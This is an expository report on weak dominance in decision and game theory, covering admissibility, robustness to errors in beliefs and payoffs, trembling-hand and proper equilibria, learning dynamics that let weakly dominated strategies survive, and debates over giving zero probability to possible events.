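# Weak dominance and robustness to small errors in beliefs

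## Dominance, beliefs and three kinds of error

In decision theory and game theory, one strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and does better in at least one case. Someone choosing between the two seems to need no further information, even about how likely the cases are, because the dominating strategy will do at least as well and might do better. This makes weak dominance attractive when people must act, or write rules for others to act under, without good estimates of probabilities. But whether one strategy weakly dominates another depends on which cases are listed and what payoffs are assigned to them, and either may be slightly wrong. So it matters which small errors would change the recommendation.

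The idea comes from statistics. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, called a statistical procedure admissible if no other did at least as well in every state of nature and better in some. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), treated admissibility as a condition on sensible choice under uncertainty in general. The difficulty has always been that weak dominance allows ties. When two strategies give exactly the same payoff, a change of any size can make one better than the other.

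### Comparing strategies state by state

A state is one of the ways the world might be that the agent does not control. In a game, the states are the other players' choices, and with several other players a single state is a complete list of what each of them does. A payoff is a number for how good the result is for the agent, given her strategy and the state. Two strategies and two states are enough for most of what follows:

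| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

A belief is a probability distribution over the states. A strategy's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the different states, each multiplied by the probability of that state. If the agent gives state 1 probability p and state 2 probability 1 − p, the expected payoff of A is 1 whatever p is, and the expected payoff of B is p. A is therefore ahead by 1 − p, which is 0.4 when p is 0.6, 0.001 when p is 0.999, and 0 when p is 1.

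A best reply to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under that belief. If the agent is certain of state 1, both A and B are best replies. If her belief has full support, meaning it gives every listed state a probability above zero, only A is a best reply.

Strategy A strictly dominates B if it has a higher payoff in every state. In the table, A doesn't strictly dominate B because they tie in state 1. But A does weakly dominate B, which requires only that u(A, s) ≥ u(B, s) for every state s and u(A, s) > u(B, s) for at least one, where u(A, s) is the payoff of A in state s.

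Bonanno (2015), in an open-access game theory textbook, uses a real case from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets the full $100,000. If both steal, neither gets anything. Suppose Sarah cares only about her own winnings. If Steven splits, she gets $100,000 by stealing and $50,000 by splitting. If Steven steals, her two choices tie, because she gets nothing either way. Stealing therefore weakly dominates splitting for her.

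So far, the comparison has been between two strategies. A strategy is called weakly dominant, without reference to a particular alternative, if it weakly dominates every other strategy that is not equivalent to it. Two strategies are equivalent if they give the same payoff in every state. The definition excludes equivalent strategies because a player can have duplicates. In one of Bonanno's examples, a player has two strategies that both give her payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 against the opponent's three choices. Her other two strategies do worse, and both duplicates count as weakly dominant.

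Usage varies between authors. Bonanno uses "weakly dominates" only when the dominance is weak but not strict. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) calls a strategy "dominant" if it is a best response to anything the players might do, which is equivalent to Bonanno's "weakly dominant". In this report, strict dominance counts as a special case of weak dominance.

Most decisions contain no weakly dominant strategy. What they nearly always contain is admissible ones, and the two words are easy to confuse. An admissible (or undominated) strategy is one that no other strategy weakly dominates. Here "other strategy" includes mixed strategies, in which the agent picks among her options at random with fixed probabilities. Consider:

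| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 |

All three strategies are admissible and none is weakly dominant. C is a best reply when the probability of state 1 is at least 2/3, D when it is at most 1/3, and E when it is in between. If both of E's payoffs are lowered to 1, neither C nor D dominates E, since each yields 0 in one state. But an agent who tosses a fair coin between C and D expects 1.5 in either state, so the coin toss strictly dominates E. If the definition excluded mixed strategies, E would count as admissible even though no belief makes it a best reply.

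In a finite game, a strategy is admissible if and only if it is a best reply to at least one full-support belief, meaning a belief that gives positive probability to every combination of the other players' strategies. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) calls this the standard equivalence. A weakly dominant strategy meets a much stronger condition, because it is a best reply to every belief. Admissibility implies only that a player who rules nothing out could reasonably choose the strategy, and the same may be true of all the player's other strategies.

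The last tool is Nash equilibrium: a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. It sits awkwardly with weak dominance, and the A/B table is enough to show why. Its numbers are one player's payoffs in a game that the economist Larry Samuelson studied in 1992, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses as a running example. Ann chooses the row, Bob chooses the column (and so the state), and each cell gives Ann's payoff first:

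| | Bob: left (state 1) | Bob: right (state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

A with left is a Nash equilibrium, but there are others. If Bob is sure to play left, Ann gets 1 from either row, so any mixture of A and B is a best reply for her. Left is a best reply for Bob as long as Ann plays A at least half the time. So there are equilibria in which Ann plays B, which A weakly dominates, with any probability up to one half. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a paper on games between players whose strategies are transparent to each other, counts this against Nash equilibrium as a guide to such games. Nash equilibrium allows Ann to play B because it requires only a best reply to what the others actually do, and Bob never plays right in these equilibria.

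### What an agent can get wrong

The simplest error is about the probabilities of the listed states. For example, an agent might think state 1 has probability 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.3. This error doesn't affect the choice between A and B, and weak dominance in general is fairly robust to wrong probabilities.

With several opponents, a player can be right about the probabilities of each one's moves but wrong about how those moves are correlated. In an example by Brandenburger and Friedenberg, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles faces Ann, who plays up or down, and Bob, who plays left or right. Charles's strategy x gives him 3 if Ann plays up, z gives him 3 if she plays down, and y gives him 2 if the others play up-left or down-right. Each strategy gives him 0 otherwise. Suppose Charles knows that each of the four moves has probability one half. If he thinks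 Ann and Bob choose independently, y has an expected payoff of 1, against 1.5 for x and z. If he thinks up always goes with left and down with right, y has an expected payoff of 2 and is his best reply. A belief, as defined above, covers the opponents' joint choices, so a mistake about the correlation is also an error in probabilities.

Another kind of error is about the payoffs. Bonanno stresses that the sums of money on *Golden Balls* do not settle what Sarah should do, because payoffs measure what she cares about, which an outsider may be wrong about. If she prefers an even split to taking everything, because she values fairness, and would rather Steven got the money than nobody did, then splitting strictly dominates stealing. A much smaller correction, at a tie in the payoffs, can also be enough to destroy weak dominance. If Sarah is as greedy as before, but would rather Steven got something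 when she gets nothing anyway, then stealing is still better if Steven splits, but splitting is better if he steals, so neither strategy dominates the other.

The agent may also have the structure of the table wrong, for example by leaving out a state. If we add a state 3 to the A/B table in which A yields 0 and B yields 1, A no longer weakly dominates B, and B becomes admissible. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* makes the general point that admissibility is always relative to the set of strategies the agent finds plausible for the other player, and that enlarging this set can make an inadmissible strategy of the agent's admissible.

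Leaving out a state is worse than giving it probability zero. A state with probability zero still has a column in the payoff table, so a reader can see which strategy would do better there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between believing that an opponent's move is impossible and being unable to conceive of it. Ordinary models of belief can represent the belief that a move is impossible, but they need substantial additions to represent the inability to conceive of it.

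Everything above assumes that choosing A or B doesn't change the probabilities of the states, and the other structural mistake is to assume this when it is false. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Ann and Bob each cooperate or defect. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting strictly dominates, because it gets her one point more whatever Bob does. But if Bob sees Ann's choice and will match it, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The matching doesn't have to be perfect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the probability that Bob cooperates is greater when she cooperates than when she defects, by a difference of more than 1/3.

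This failure cannot happen in the A/B table. A yields 1 in both states and B never yields more than 1, so no dependence between act and state could make B better than A. Few cases of dominance are this safe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, but the dependence can still matter because the worst result of defecting (1) is below the best result of cooperating (3).

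The boundaries between these errors depend partly on how the agent describes the problem. John Harsanyi, whose papers of 1967–68 introduced the standard model of games with incomplete information, argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game can be recast as uncertainty about payoffs. An agent can then recast uncertainty about payoffs as uncertainty about states. If she suspects that B might really pay 1.01 in state 1, she can split that state into one where B pays 1 and one where it pays 1.01, and assign a probability to each. But B now does better than A in one of the states, so A no longer weakly dominates it. Each doubt she includes this way adds a state in which A must do at least as well as B, and she can only include doubts that have occurred to her.

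### Staying optimal and staying nearly optimal

Suppose a strategy is a best reply given the agent's own table and belief, but the truth differs slightly from these. People who call the strategy robust sometimes mean that it is still a best reply, and sometimes that any loss from choosing it shrinks to zero as the error does. A strategy can be robust in the second sense without being robust in the first.

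Suppose B's payoff in state 1 of the A/B table is corrected from 1 to 1.01, and an agent rightly gives state 1 probability 0.999. A is worth 1 and B about 1.009, so her choice of A is no longer optimal, but she loses less than 0.01 in expected payoff. More generally, if every payoff in the table is off by at most ε, so is each strategy's expected payoff. The strategy that looked best may be worth ε less than she thought, and its rival ε more, so she loses at most 2ε. A strategy that leads every rival by more than 2ε in expected payoff therefore stays optimal after the correction. If two strategies tie for best, an error of any positive size can make either one suboptimal.

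The bound of 2ε holds for any best reply and does not depend on dominance. Small errors in probabilities also cause only small losses, as long as the payoffs are bounded. In the table with C, D and E, an agent who puts state 1 at 0.67 will choose C. If the true probability is 0.65, C is worth 1.95 and E is worth 2, so C is no longer optimal and she loses 0.05. An agent who is content to be nearly optimal, and is sure that her errors are small, therefore gains little from weak dominance. Its added benefit is protection against large errors in the probabilities. If the true probability of state 1 is zero, the agent who chose C gets 0 where D would have given her 3, while the agent who chose A over B still loses nothing.

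Missing states can break both kinds of robustness at once. Suppose the A/B table omits a state with a true probability of one in a thousand, in which A's payoff is −5,000 and B's is 0. A's expected payoff is then about −4, and B's is between 0 and 1. The agent overlooked very little probability, but her expected loss from choosing A is more than four times what A was supposed to be worth, because the payoffs in the states she listed don't limit the payoffs in the one she left out.

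## Errors in probabilities and mistakes by opponents

If an agent has listed the right states and the right payoffs, a weakly dominant strategy protects her completely against wrong probabilities. The proof takes a few lines. Let μ(s) be the probability she gives to state s. The expected payoff of A minus the expected payoff of B is the sum, over all the states, of

μ(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)].

If A weakly dominates B, the bracket is never negative. Probabilities are never negative either, so the sum is nonnegative for any μ. The same argument applies to every alternative to a weakly dominant strategy, so that strategy is a best reply to every belief. Conversely, a strategy that is a best reply to every belief is a best reply when the agent is certain of any one state, so no other strategy does better in any state.

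The sum is positive exactly when μ gives positive probability to at least one state in which A does better than B. So a weakly dominant strategy is the only best reply, apart from any equivalent strategies, when the agent gives positive probability, for each rival strategy, to at least one state in which the dominant strategy does better. A full-support belief always satisfies this condition, but a belief that rules out many states can also satisfy it.

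In the A/B table, A's expected payoff exceeds B's by the probability of state 2, so B is optimal only if that probability is exactly zero. On *Golden Balls*, if Sarah cares only about her own winnings, her expected gain from stealing rather than splitting is $50,000 times the probability that Steven splits. She can therefore prefer stealing without judging how trustworthy Steven is, as long as she thinks there is some chance that he will split. This doesn't settle whether she could reasonably put that chance at exactly zero.

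### Admissible strategies and full-support beliefs

When there is no weakly dominant strategy, the agent has to rely on admissibility instead. Economists usually cite Pearce (1984), *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, for the earlier theorem that a strategy in a finite game is admissible exactly when it is a best reply to some full-support belief.

Half of the theorem follows from the sum above. Suppose some mixture of other strategies weakly dominates a strategy Z. Under any full-support belief, the mixture then has a strictly higher expected payoff than Z. The mixture's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the strategies in it, so at least one of those strategies also has a higher expected payoff than Z. Z is therefore not a best reply to any full-support belief.

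It remains to show that if Z is not a best reply to any full-support belief, some mixture weakly dominates it. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove this with a method they take from Peter Fishburn, and it works as follows:

1. For a given belief, write down how far each of Z's rivals leads Z in expected payoff. With n rivals this gives n numbers, which we can treat as a point in n-dimensional space.
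2. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so averaging two beliefs also averages their points. The points for all the full-support beliefs therefore form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
3. Z is a best reply to a belief only if no rival has a positive lead, so that every coordinate of the point is zero or negative. By assumption, no full-support belief has such a point.
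4. The convex set therefore doesn't touch the region in which all the coordinates are zero or negative. A separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees that we can find weights for the rivals, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, for which the weighted average lead over Z is never negative and is positive for at least one belief.
5. These weights define a mixed strategy. Full-support beliefs can come as close as we like to certainty about any single state, so the mixture does at least as well as Z in every state. Its lead is positive under some belief, so it must do better than Z in at least one state.

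Textbooks often argue in the other direction. They treat each strategy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states, and the slope of the separating plane gives the belief that makes the strategy optimal. Pearce's own proof used the existence of equilibria in zero-sum games.

Here is an example in which only a mixture does the dominating:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
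|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Neither X nor Y weakly dominates Z, since each yields 0 in a state where Z yields 2. But tossing a fair coin to choose between X and Y yields expected values of 2, 2 and 1 in the three states, so it weakly dominates Z.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the states. X's expected payoff exceeds Z's by 2(p₁ − p₂) + p₃, and Y's exceeds Z's by 2(p₂ − p₁) + p₃. Z is a best reply only if neither difference is positive. The two differences add up to 2p₃, so p₃ must be zero, and then p₁ and p₂ must be equal. Z is therefore a best reply only when the probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Under any other belief, the agent's expected payoff from Z is 2|p₁ − p₂| + p₃ lower than from the better of X and Y. If the true probabilities are 0.51, 0.49 and 0, choosing Z lowers her expected payoff by 0.04.

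She doesn't need Z even under the one belief that makes it optimal, because X and Y are also worth 2 under that belief. Cheng and Börgers prove a general version of this. A strategy is the *only* best reply to some belief if and only if it is admissible and no mixture of other strategies gives the same payoffs in every state. If no two strategies are duplicates, the strategies that meet this condition are also the smallest set an agent can limit herself to and still have a best reply to every belief. So an agent can cross out all her weakly dominated strategies before thinking about probabilities, without lowering the highest expected payoff she can get. Crossing out another player's strategies is riskier, because it requires an assumption about what that player believes.

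A mixture of admissible strategies is not always admissible. In a game from *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, a player has three strategies that pay (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (2, 2, 1) against the opponent's three moves. All three are admissible, but a fair coin toss between the first two has expected payoffs of (2, 2, 0), which the third weakly dominates. The game is symmetric, and both players tossing the coin is a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is admissible under an older definition, which Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe proposed in 1995, because that definition requires only that no individual strategy in the mixture be weakly dominated.

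Statisticians have a similar pair of results. Thomas Ferguson proved in his 1967 textbook that a statistical procedure is admissible if it is optimal under some full-support belief about the state of nature, and that every admissible procedure is optimal under some belief. According to Cheng and Börgers, statisticians do not seem to have noticed that the belief in the second result can also have full support.

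### Infinitely many states and several opponents

The theorem is about finite games, but part of it also holds when there are infinitely many states. If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, full-support beliefs exist, such as one that gives the states probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The separation argument still works if the agent has finitely many strategies and bounded payoffs.

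The difficulty comes when the states form a continuum, because no belief can give every point a positive probability. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1. A always yields 1, and B yields 1 except at exactly 0.5, where it yields 0. A weakly dominates B. But an agent who thinks all the numbers are equally likely gives 0.5 a probability of zero, so A and B tie for her, even though she gives every interval a positive probability. The tie depends on B's payoff jumping at a single point. If payoffs change continuously with the state and A beats B at some number, then A also beats B throughout a small interval around it, so an agent who gives every interval a positive probability strictly prefers A.

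Cheng and Börgers' general theorem has the same limit. When the set of possible situations is infinite-dimensional, an admissible option is still optimal in some situation, but that situation may no longer correspond to a full-support belief. Their example of this failure concerns choices between monetary lotteries, where the agent's utility function for money varies, not her belief about a state.

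*Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002), a survey of equilibrium concepts, states the theorem for beliefs in which the moves of several opponents can be correlated. If a player instead insists that her opponents choose independently, some admissible strategies are no longer best replies to any belief she could hold.

Charles's strategy y, in the example by Brandenburger and Friedenberg, is one of these. It gives him 2 if Ann and Bob play up-left or down-right, while x gives him 3 if Ann plays up and z gives him 3 if she plays down. Suppose Ann plays up with probability p and Bob chooses independently of her. Whatever Bob's probabilities are, the chance of up-left or down-right is no greater than the larger of p and 1 − p. So y is worth at most twice that larger number, while the better of x and z is worth three times it, and y is never a best reply under independence. But suppose Charles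 assigns probability 0.49 to each of up-left and down-right, and 0.01 to each of the other two combinations. This belief has full support, and under it y is worth 1.96 while x and z are each worth only 1.5, so y is admissible. If Charles wrongly assumed independence, he would discard y, which could lower his expected payoff by as much as 0.5.

### Opponents who make mistakes

In some Nash equilibria of Samuelson's game, Ann can play B because Bob never plays right. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) excluded such equilibria by assuming that no player is completely reliable.

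In Selten's model, a player who intends to play one strategy may slip, through what he called "momentary insanity", and play something else. Slips are rare, but every move has some chance of happening by mistake, and the players take this into account when choosing their strategies. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect (or trembling-hand perfect) if it is a limit of equilibria of these games with slips as the probability of slipping goes to zero. When the players move simultaneously, an equivalent test is easier to apply. An equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of strategies for the players gives every move a positive probability and converges to the equilibrium, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies at every step of the sequence. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium.

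Two players can each press a button or leave it alone. If both press, each gets 1. Otherwise neither gets anything. Both leaving the button alone is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to press. But if the other player presses by accident with probability ε > 0, pressing is worth ε and leaving the button alone is worth 0, so pressing is the only best reply, however small ε is. The only perfect equilibrium is for both to press. Likewise, in Samuelson's game, the only perfect equilibrium is for Ann to play A and Bob to play left.

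A strategy in a perfect equilibrium is always admissible, because it is a best reply to opponents who play every move with positive probability. With two players, every equilibrium in admissible strategies is also perfect. Suppose Ann's equilibrium strategy is admissible. By the theorem above, it is a best reply to some full-support belief about Bob. Because Bob is the only opponent, this belief is also a strategy he could play. Ann's strategy is a best reply to Bob's equilibrium strategy too, and because expected payoffs are linear, it is a best reply to any mixture of the two. We can therefore let Bob play his equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − ε and the full-support strategy with probability ε, and let ε go to zero. The same construction works for Bob's equilibrium strategy.

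With three players this can fail, because a belief that correlates two opponents' moves does not correspond to any pair of strategies that they choose independently. Suppose Ann always does better by playing up and Bob always does better by playing left, and Charles has these payoffs:

| | Up-left | Up-right | Down-left | Down-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

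It is an equilibrium for Ann to play up, Bob to play left and Charles to play V. V is admissible, because it is better than W when the others play down-right. But suppose Ann and Bob each slip independently with probability 0.01. W does better if exactly one of them slips, which has probability 0.0198, and V does better if both do, which has probability 0.0001, so W's expected payoff is higher by 0.0197. As long as slips are rare and independent, a single slip is more likely than a double one, so V is never a best reply and the equilibrium is not perfect. Charles could be right to choose V if Ann and Bob are likely to slip together, say because they both misread the same instructions, but Selten's test assumes that their slips are independent.

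Independence causes a different problem when there are very many players. *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2021) describes drivers who choose between a highway and a narrower road. The highway always takes half an hour. The road also takes half an hour if no more than half of the drivers use it, but it becomes congested if more do, and takes an hour if everyone does. The highway weakly dominates the road, since it is never slower and sometimes faster. But it is still a Nash equilibrium for half of the drivers to take each route.

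This equilibrium survives independent mistakes. If each of infinitely many drivers takes the wrong route with the same small probability, then by the law of large numbers as many drivers move from the highway to the road as from the road to the highway. Exactly half still use each route, the road still takes half an hour, and nobody has a reason to avoid it. Chen and colleagues therefore add uncertainty about the overall traffic as well. If a driver thinks there is a 1% chance that the share of drivers on the road is anything from zero to one, with all values equally likely, the road takes her 4.5 seconds longer on average than the highway, so the highway is her only best reply.

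Whether an equilibrium is perfect also depends on which mistakes are possible. Suppose the players in the button game can also kick the machine. The kicker always loses 10, and if the other player was pressing the button, she gets a shock and loses 2. No player would kick intentionally, because pressing and leaving the button alone are both always better. But leaving it alone is now admissible, since it is the better choice if the other player kicks. If accidental kicks are much more common than accidental presses, both players should leave the button alone, so this is now a perfect equilibrium. Van Damme reports that Roger Myerson saw this as a defect in Selten's definition, since adding strictly dominated strategies shouldn't make new equilibria acceptable. In 1978 Myerson proposed proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make worse mistakes much less often. An accidental kick is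 then much less likely than an accidental press, and the only proper equilibrium is for both to press.

None of this protects a player from her own mistakes. In a game that van Damme describes, player 1 decides whether to let player 2 make a choice or to make one herself later. She gets 1 if the choice is correct and 0 if it isn't, whoever makes it. The plan "keep the decision and then choose correctly" gives her 1 whatever player 2 would have done, so it weakly dominates handing over. The two plans have the same payoffs as A and B in the A/B table. But suppose she thinks she has a 2% chance of slipping, while player 2 has only a 1% chance. Then her expected payoff is 0.98 if she keeps the decision and 0.99 if she hands it over.

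Selten's definition applies to each move separately, so it allows an equilibrium in which player 1 hands over, even though handing over is weakly dominated. In 1984, van Damme proposed an alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players take account of each other's slips but ignore their own. Jean-François Mertens later argued that this is the better concept. Quasi-perfect equilibrium makes sense for a player who can rely on herself to carry out her plan. If she can't, her payoffs will differ from those in the table.

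Selten's definition requires every move to have a positive probability, which is impossible if a player chooses from a continuum. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) avoids this problem by considering the possible kinds of mistake one at a time. For each probability distribution over a player's actions, there must be strategies arbitrarily close to the equilibrium that give positive probability to every set of actions that has positive probability under that distribution. There must also be best replies to these strategies that are arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. In finite games, this definition is equivalent to Selten's.

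The paper illustrates the difference with a continuous version of the button game. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and each gets 1 if both choose exactly 1. Otherwise they get nothing. Simon and Stinchcombe's earlier approach, intended for games with continuous payoffs, requires only that mistakes can fall in every interval. In this game, it allows both players to choose uniformly at random, although they then almost certainly get nothing. Under the 2025 definition, both must choose 1.

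Weakly dominant strategies pass the new test in every game it covers, because they are best replies whatever mistakes opponents make. The paper also proves that, under certain continuity conditions, a player who has a weakly dominant strategy uses one in every perfect equilibrium. In infinite games, however, players can use inadmissible strategies in a perfect equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, two players each name a positive whole number or infinity. A player who names exactly one more than the other gets 1 divided by her own number, and otherwise gets nothing. A player who names infinity always gets nothing, so every number from 2 upwards weakly dominates infinity. Yet the only equilibrium is for both players to name infinity, because if either might name a finite number, the other would want to name one more. This equilibrium is perfect under the 2025 definition, even though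 both players' strategies are inadmissible.

### Why learning may not eliminate weakly dominated strategies

A perfect equilibrium excludes B however unlikely state 2 is, but if state 2 has a probability of 0.001, choosing B lowers the agent's expected payoff by only 0.001. In general, her expected loss is at most the probability of the states in which A is better, multiplied by A's largest advantage in any of them. This loss isn't always negligible, since if there is a 0.001 chance that Steven will split, Sarah gives up $50 on average by splitting. But when the loss is small, the agent has little incentive to correct her mistake, and she may never find out about it.

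Suppose she faces the A/B table 1,000 times, and state 2 has a probability of 0.001 each time. There is a 37% chance that state 2 never occurs, in which case A and B would have given her the same payoffs every time. This doesn't matter if she chooses a best reply to a full-support belief, because she picks A from the start. But if she learns only by comparing the payoffs from A and B, in that case she will find no difference between them.

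The same problem affects populations in which people gradually copy more successful strategies. Economists and biologists often describe this process with the replicator dynamics, in which the share of people using a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Let a and b be the shares using A and B. The average payoff cancels when we subtract B's growth rate from A's, so the log-odds of A against B, ln(a/b), rise at a rate equal to A's payoff minus B's. In the A/B table, this difference is q, the current probability of state 2.

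If A strictly dominated B, and always paid at least 0.1 more, the log-odds would rise by at least 0.1 per unit of time for ever, and B would die out. But with weak dominance, the log-odds rise in total by the sum of q over all time, and this can be finite. Suppose q starts at 0.1 and falls as 0.1 × e^(−t), where t is time. Then

∫₀^∞ 0.1e^(−t) dt = 0.1.

If half the population uses A at the start, the odds of A against B rise from 1 to e^0.1, or about 1.105, and A's share rises to about 52.5%. Almost half the population therefore keeps using B, a weakly dominated strategy, forever, even though A was ahead the whole time.

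The result depends on how quickly state 2 becomes rare. If q stayed at 0.1, A's share would rise from 50% to 99% in about 46 units of time, and if q stayed at 0.001, the same rise would take about 4,600. If q fell more slowly than in the example, as 0.1/(1 + t), its total over time would be infinite and B would eventually die out. But A would take about 10²⁰ units of time to reach 99%, so for practical purposes B would survive in that case too.

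In a game, state 2 can quite naturally disappear quickly, because the people who produce it are also learning. Suppose that in Samuelson's game a population of Anns repeatedly meets a population of Bobs, and that at the start 90% of the Anns play A and 10% of the Bobs play right. Bob gets 1 for playing left against A or right against B, so left has an average payoff of 0.9 and right has 0.1. Right therefore dies out at a rate of about 0.8, and as it does, the Anns who play B stop meeting the only opponents against whom they did badly. The populations settle on one of the equilibria that Selten's test excludes, with just above 91% of the Anns playing A.

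In *Evolutionary Stability in Asymmetric Games* (1992), Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed that a broad class of processes like this, including the replicator dynamics, eliminates strictly dominated strategies but can leave weakly dominated ones. Ken Binmore, John Gale and Samuelson applied the idea to the ultimatum game in *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995). In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

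Suppose there are 4 units to divide, and the proposer can either offer an equal split, which the responder always accepts, or offer 1 and keep 3. If the proposer makes the low offer, a responder who accepts gets 1, while rejecting leaves both players with 0. If the proposer offers an equal split, both kinds of responder get 2, so being willing to accept the low offer weakly dominates rejecting it. But if more than a third of responders would reject the low offer, it brings proposers less than 2 on average, and they do better by offering an equal split. Low offers then become rarer, so responders who would reject them lose out less often. The population can end up with every proposer offering an equal split and many responders still prepared to reject a low offer.

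Binmore and his coauthors found that whether responders keep rejecting low offers depends on who makes the mistakes. If some proposers always make low offers by mistake, as in Selten's model, responders who reject them always lose a little, which might be expected to eliminate rejection eventually. But mistakes by responders keep bringing back people who would reject, and when low offers are rare, the tiny loss from rejecting may remove these people no faster than they appear. Binmore and his coauthors argued that responders are likely to make more mistakes than proposers, because a wrong response to an offer that is hardly ever made loses them so little. When responders do make more mistakes, the learning process readily leads to equilibria in which rejecting survives.

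## Whether anything possible may be given zero probability

Once proposers stop making low offers, a responder who would reject them loses nothing by it. Similarly, an agent who is certain of state 1 in the A/B table gives up no expected payoff by picking B. But A would have protected her if she was wrong, so many decision theorists think that picking B is irrational even for her. To defend this, they need a principle besides expected payoff.

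The usual defense has two premises:

1. Regularity: a rational agent gives positive probability to every state she regards as possible.
2. The sure-thing premise: if A does at least as well as B in every state, and better in states that together have positive probability, a rational agent prefers A to B.

It follows that if A weakly dominates B, and the agent regards every listed state as possible, she shouldn't pick B when she could have A. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, argue this way about games. They call regularity "strict coherence", an older name they take from a 1955 paper by Abner Shimony, and apply it to a player who is just starting to think about a game. She must give positive probability to each of the other players' strategies. Without this requirement, their argument rules out only strictly dominated strategies.

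The sure-thing premise comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's own principle is about what an agent would prefer if she learned which of several events had occurred. If she would prefer A in at least one case, and would never prefer B, she should prefer A now. Even with this principle, the case against B depends on regularity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) point out in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* that everyone who maximizes expected payoff obeys the principle, including someone who is certain of state 1. For Savage, what she prefers given state 2 depends on how she chooses between options that differ only in state 2. She gives state 2 no probability, so she is indifferent between all such options. She therefore doesn't prefer A given state 2 in Savage's sense, even though she knows it pays more there.

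### Arguments for regularity

In 1980, the philosopher Brian Skyrms used a bet to argue for regularity. Suppose an agent gives an event zero probability, and someone asks her to promise, for nothing in return, to pay $1 if it happens. Her expected loss is zero, so she should consider the deal fair, even though she could lose $1 and can't gain anything. Skyrms took this to show that something is wrong with her probabilities.

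This argument doesn't help someone who wants to use regularity to defend weak dominance. Making the promise gives the agent either 0 or −1, and declining gives her 0 either way, so declining weakly dominates. Anyone who thinks it would be irrational to regard the promise as fair is already assuming that the agent should care about weak dominance.

David Lewis, also in 1980, argued from how people learn. The standard formula for the probability of E given some evidence F is

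P(E given F) = P(E and F) / P(F).

When an agent learns F, the standard rule sets her new probability for E to P(E and F)/P(F). If F has probability zero, this means dividing by zero, so the rule gives her no new probabilities to adopt. If E has probability zero, the formula gives zero for every F with positive probability, so her probability for E would stay at zero however much evidence of that kind she found for it.

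In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) replies that nobody has to define conditional probability by this formula. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi treated conditional probability as basic. In their systems, an agent can have definite probabilities given F even if F has probability zero, and learning F can raise the probability of E from zero to any value.

Easwaran suspects that most people who believe in regularity have a simpler reason. If an agent gives probability zero both to a contradiction and to something that might happen, her probabilities seem to misdescribe her, because she surely considers the second more likely. He calls this reasoning a "numerical fallacy". A full description of the agent includes the states she regards as possible as well as her probabilities. The contradiction is true in none of those states, while the other event happens in some of them, so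 the description distinguishes the two even though both have probability zero.

### Darts and endless coin tosses

Regularity is easy to satisfy in a table with two states, but it seems to be the wrong requirement in some cases with infinitely many states.

Suppose an agent thinks a dart thrown at a board is equally likely to land anywhere on it. Easwaran asks how likely the exact center of the dart's tip is to land on the vertical line that divides the board in half. A strip around this line that covers 1/n of the board has probability 1/n, and the line is only part of the strip. The line's probability must therefore be less than 1/n for every positive whole number n, and the only non-negative real number that small is zero. Yet the dart could land on the line. Similarly, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that it always lands heads is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, and so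 must be zero, although the laws of probability don't rule it out.

Hájek's talk *Staying Regular?* uses the dart to pose a choice between two options. The dart lands on a random number from 0 to 1. The first option pays a million dollars if the dart hits exactly 1/2 and nothing otherwise, and the second always pays nothing. Both have an expected payoff of zero, but the first weakly dominates the second. Hájek thinks the first option is clearly better, and that the case is a counterexample to expected utility theory as people usually interpret it.

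Lewis and Skyrms wanted to keep regularity in such cases by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson had shown how to extend the real numbers to the hyperreals, which include numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If the dart has an infinitesimal probability ε of hitting 1/2, Hájek's first option has an expected payoff of ε million dollars. This is greater than zero, so expected payoff and weak dominance agree again.

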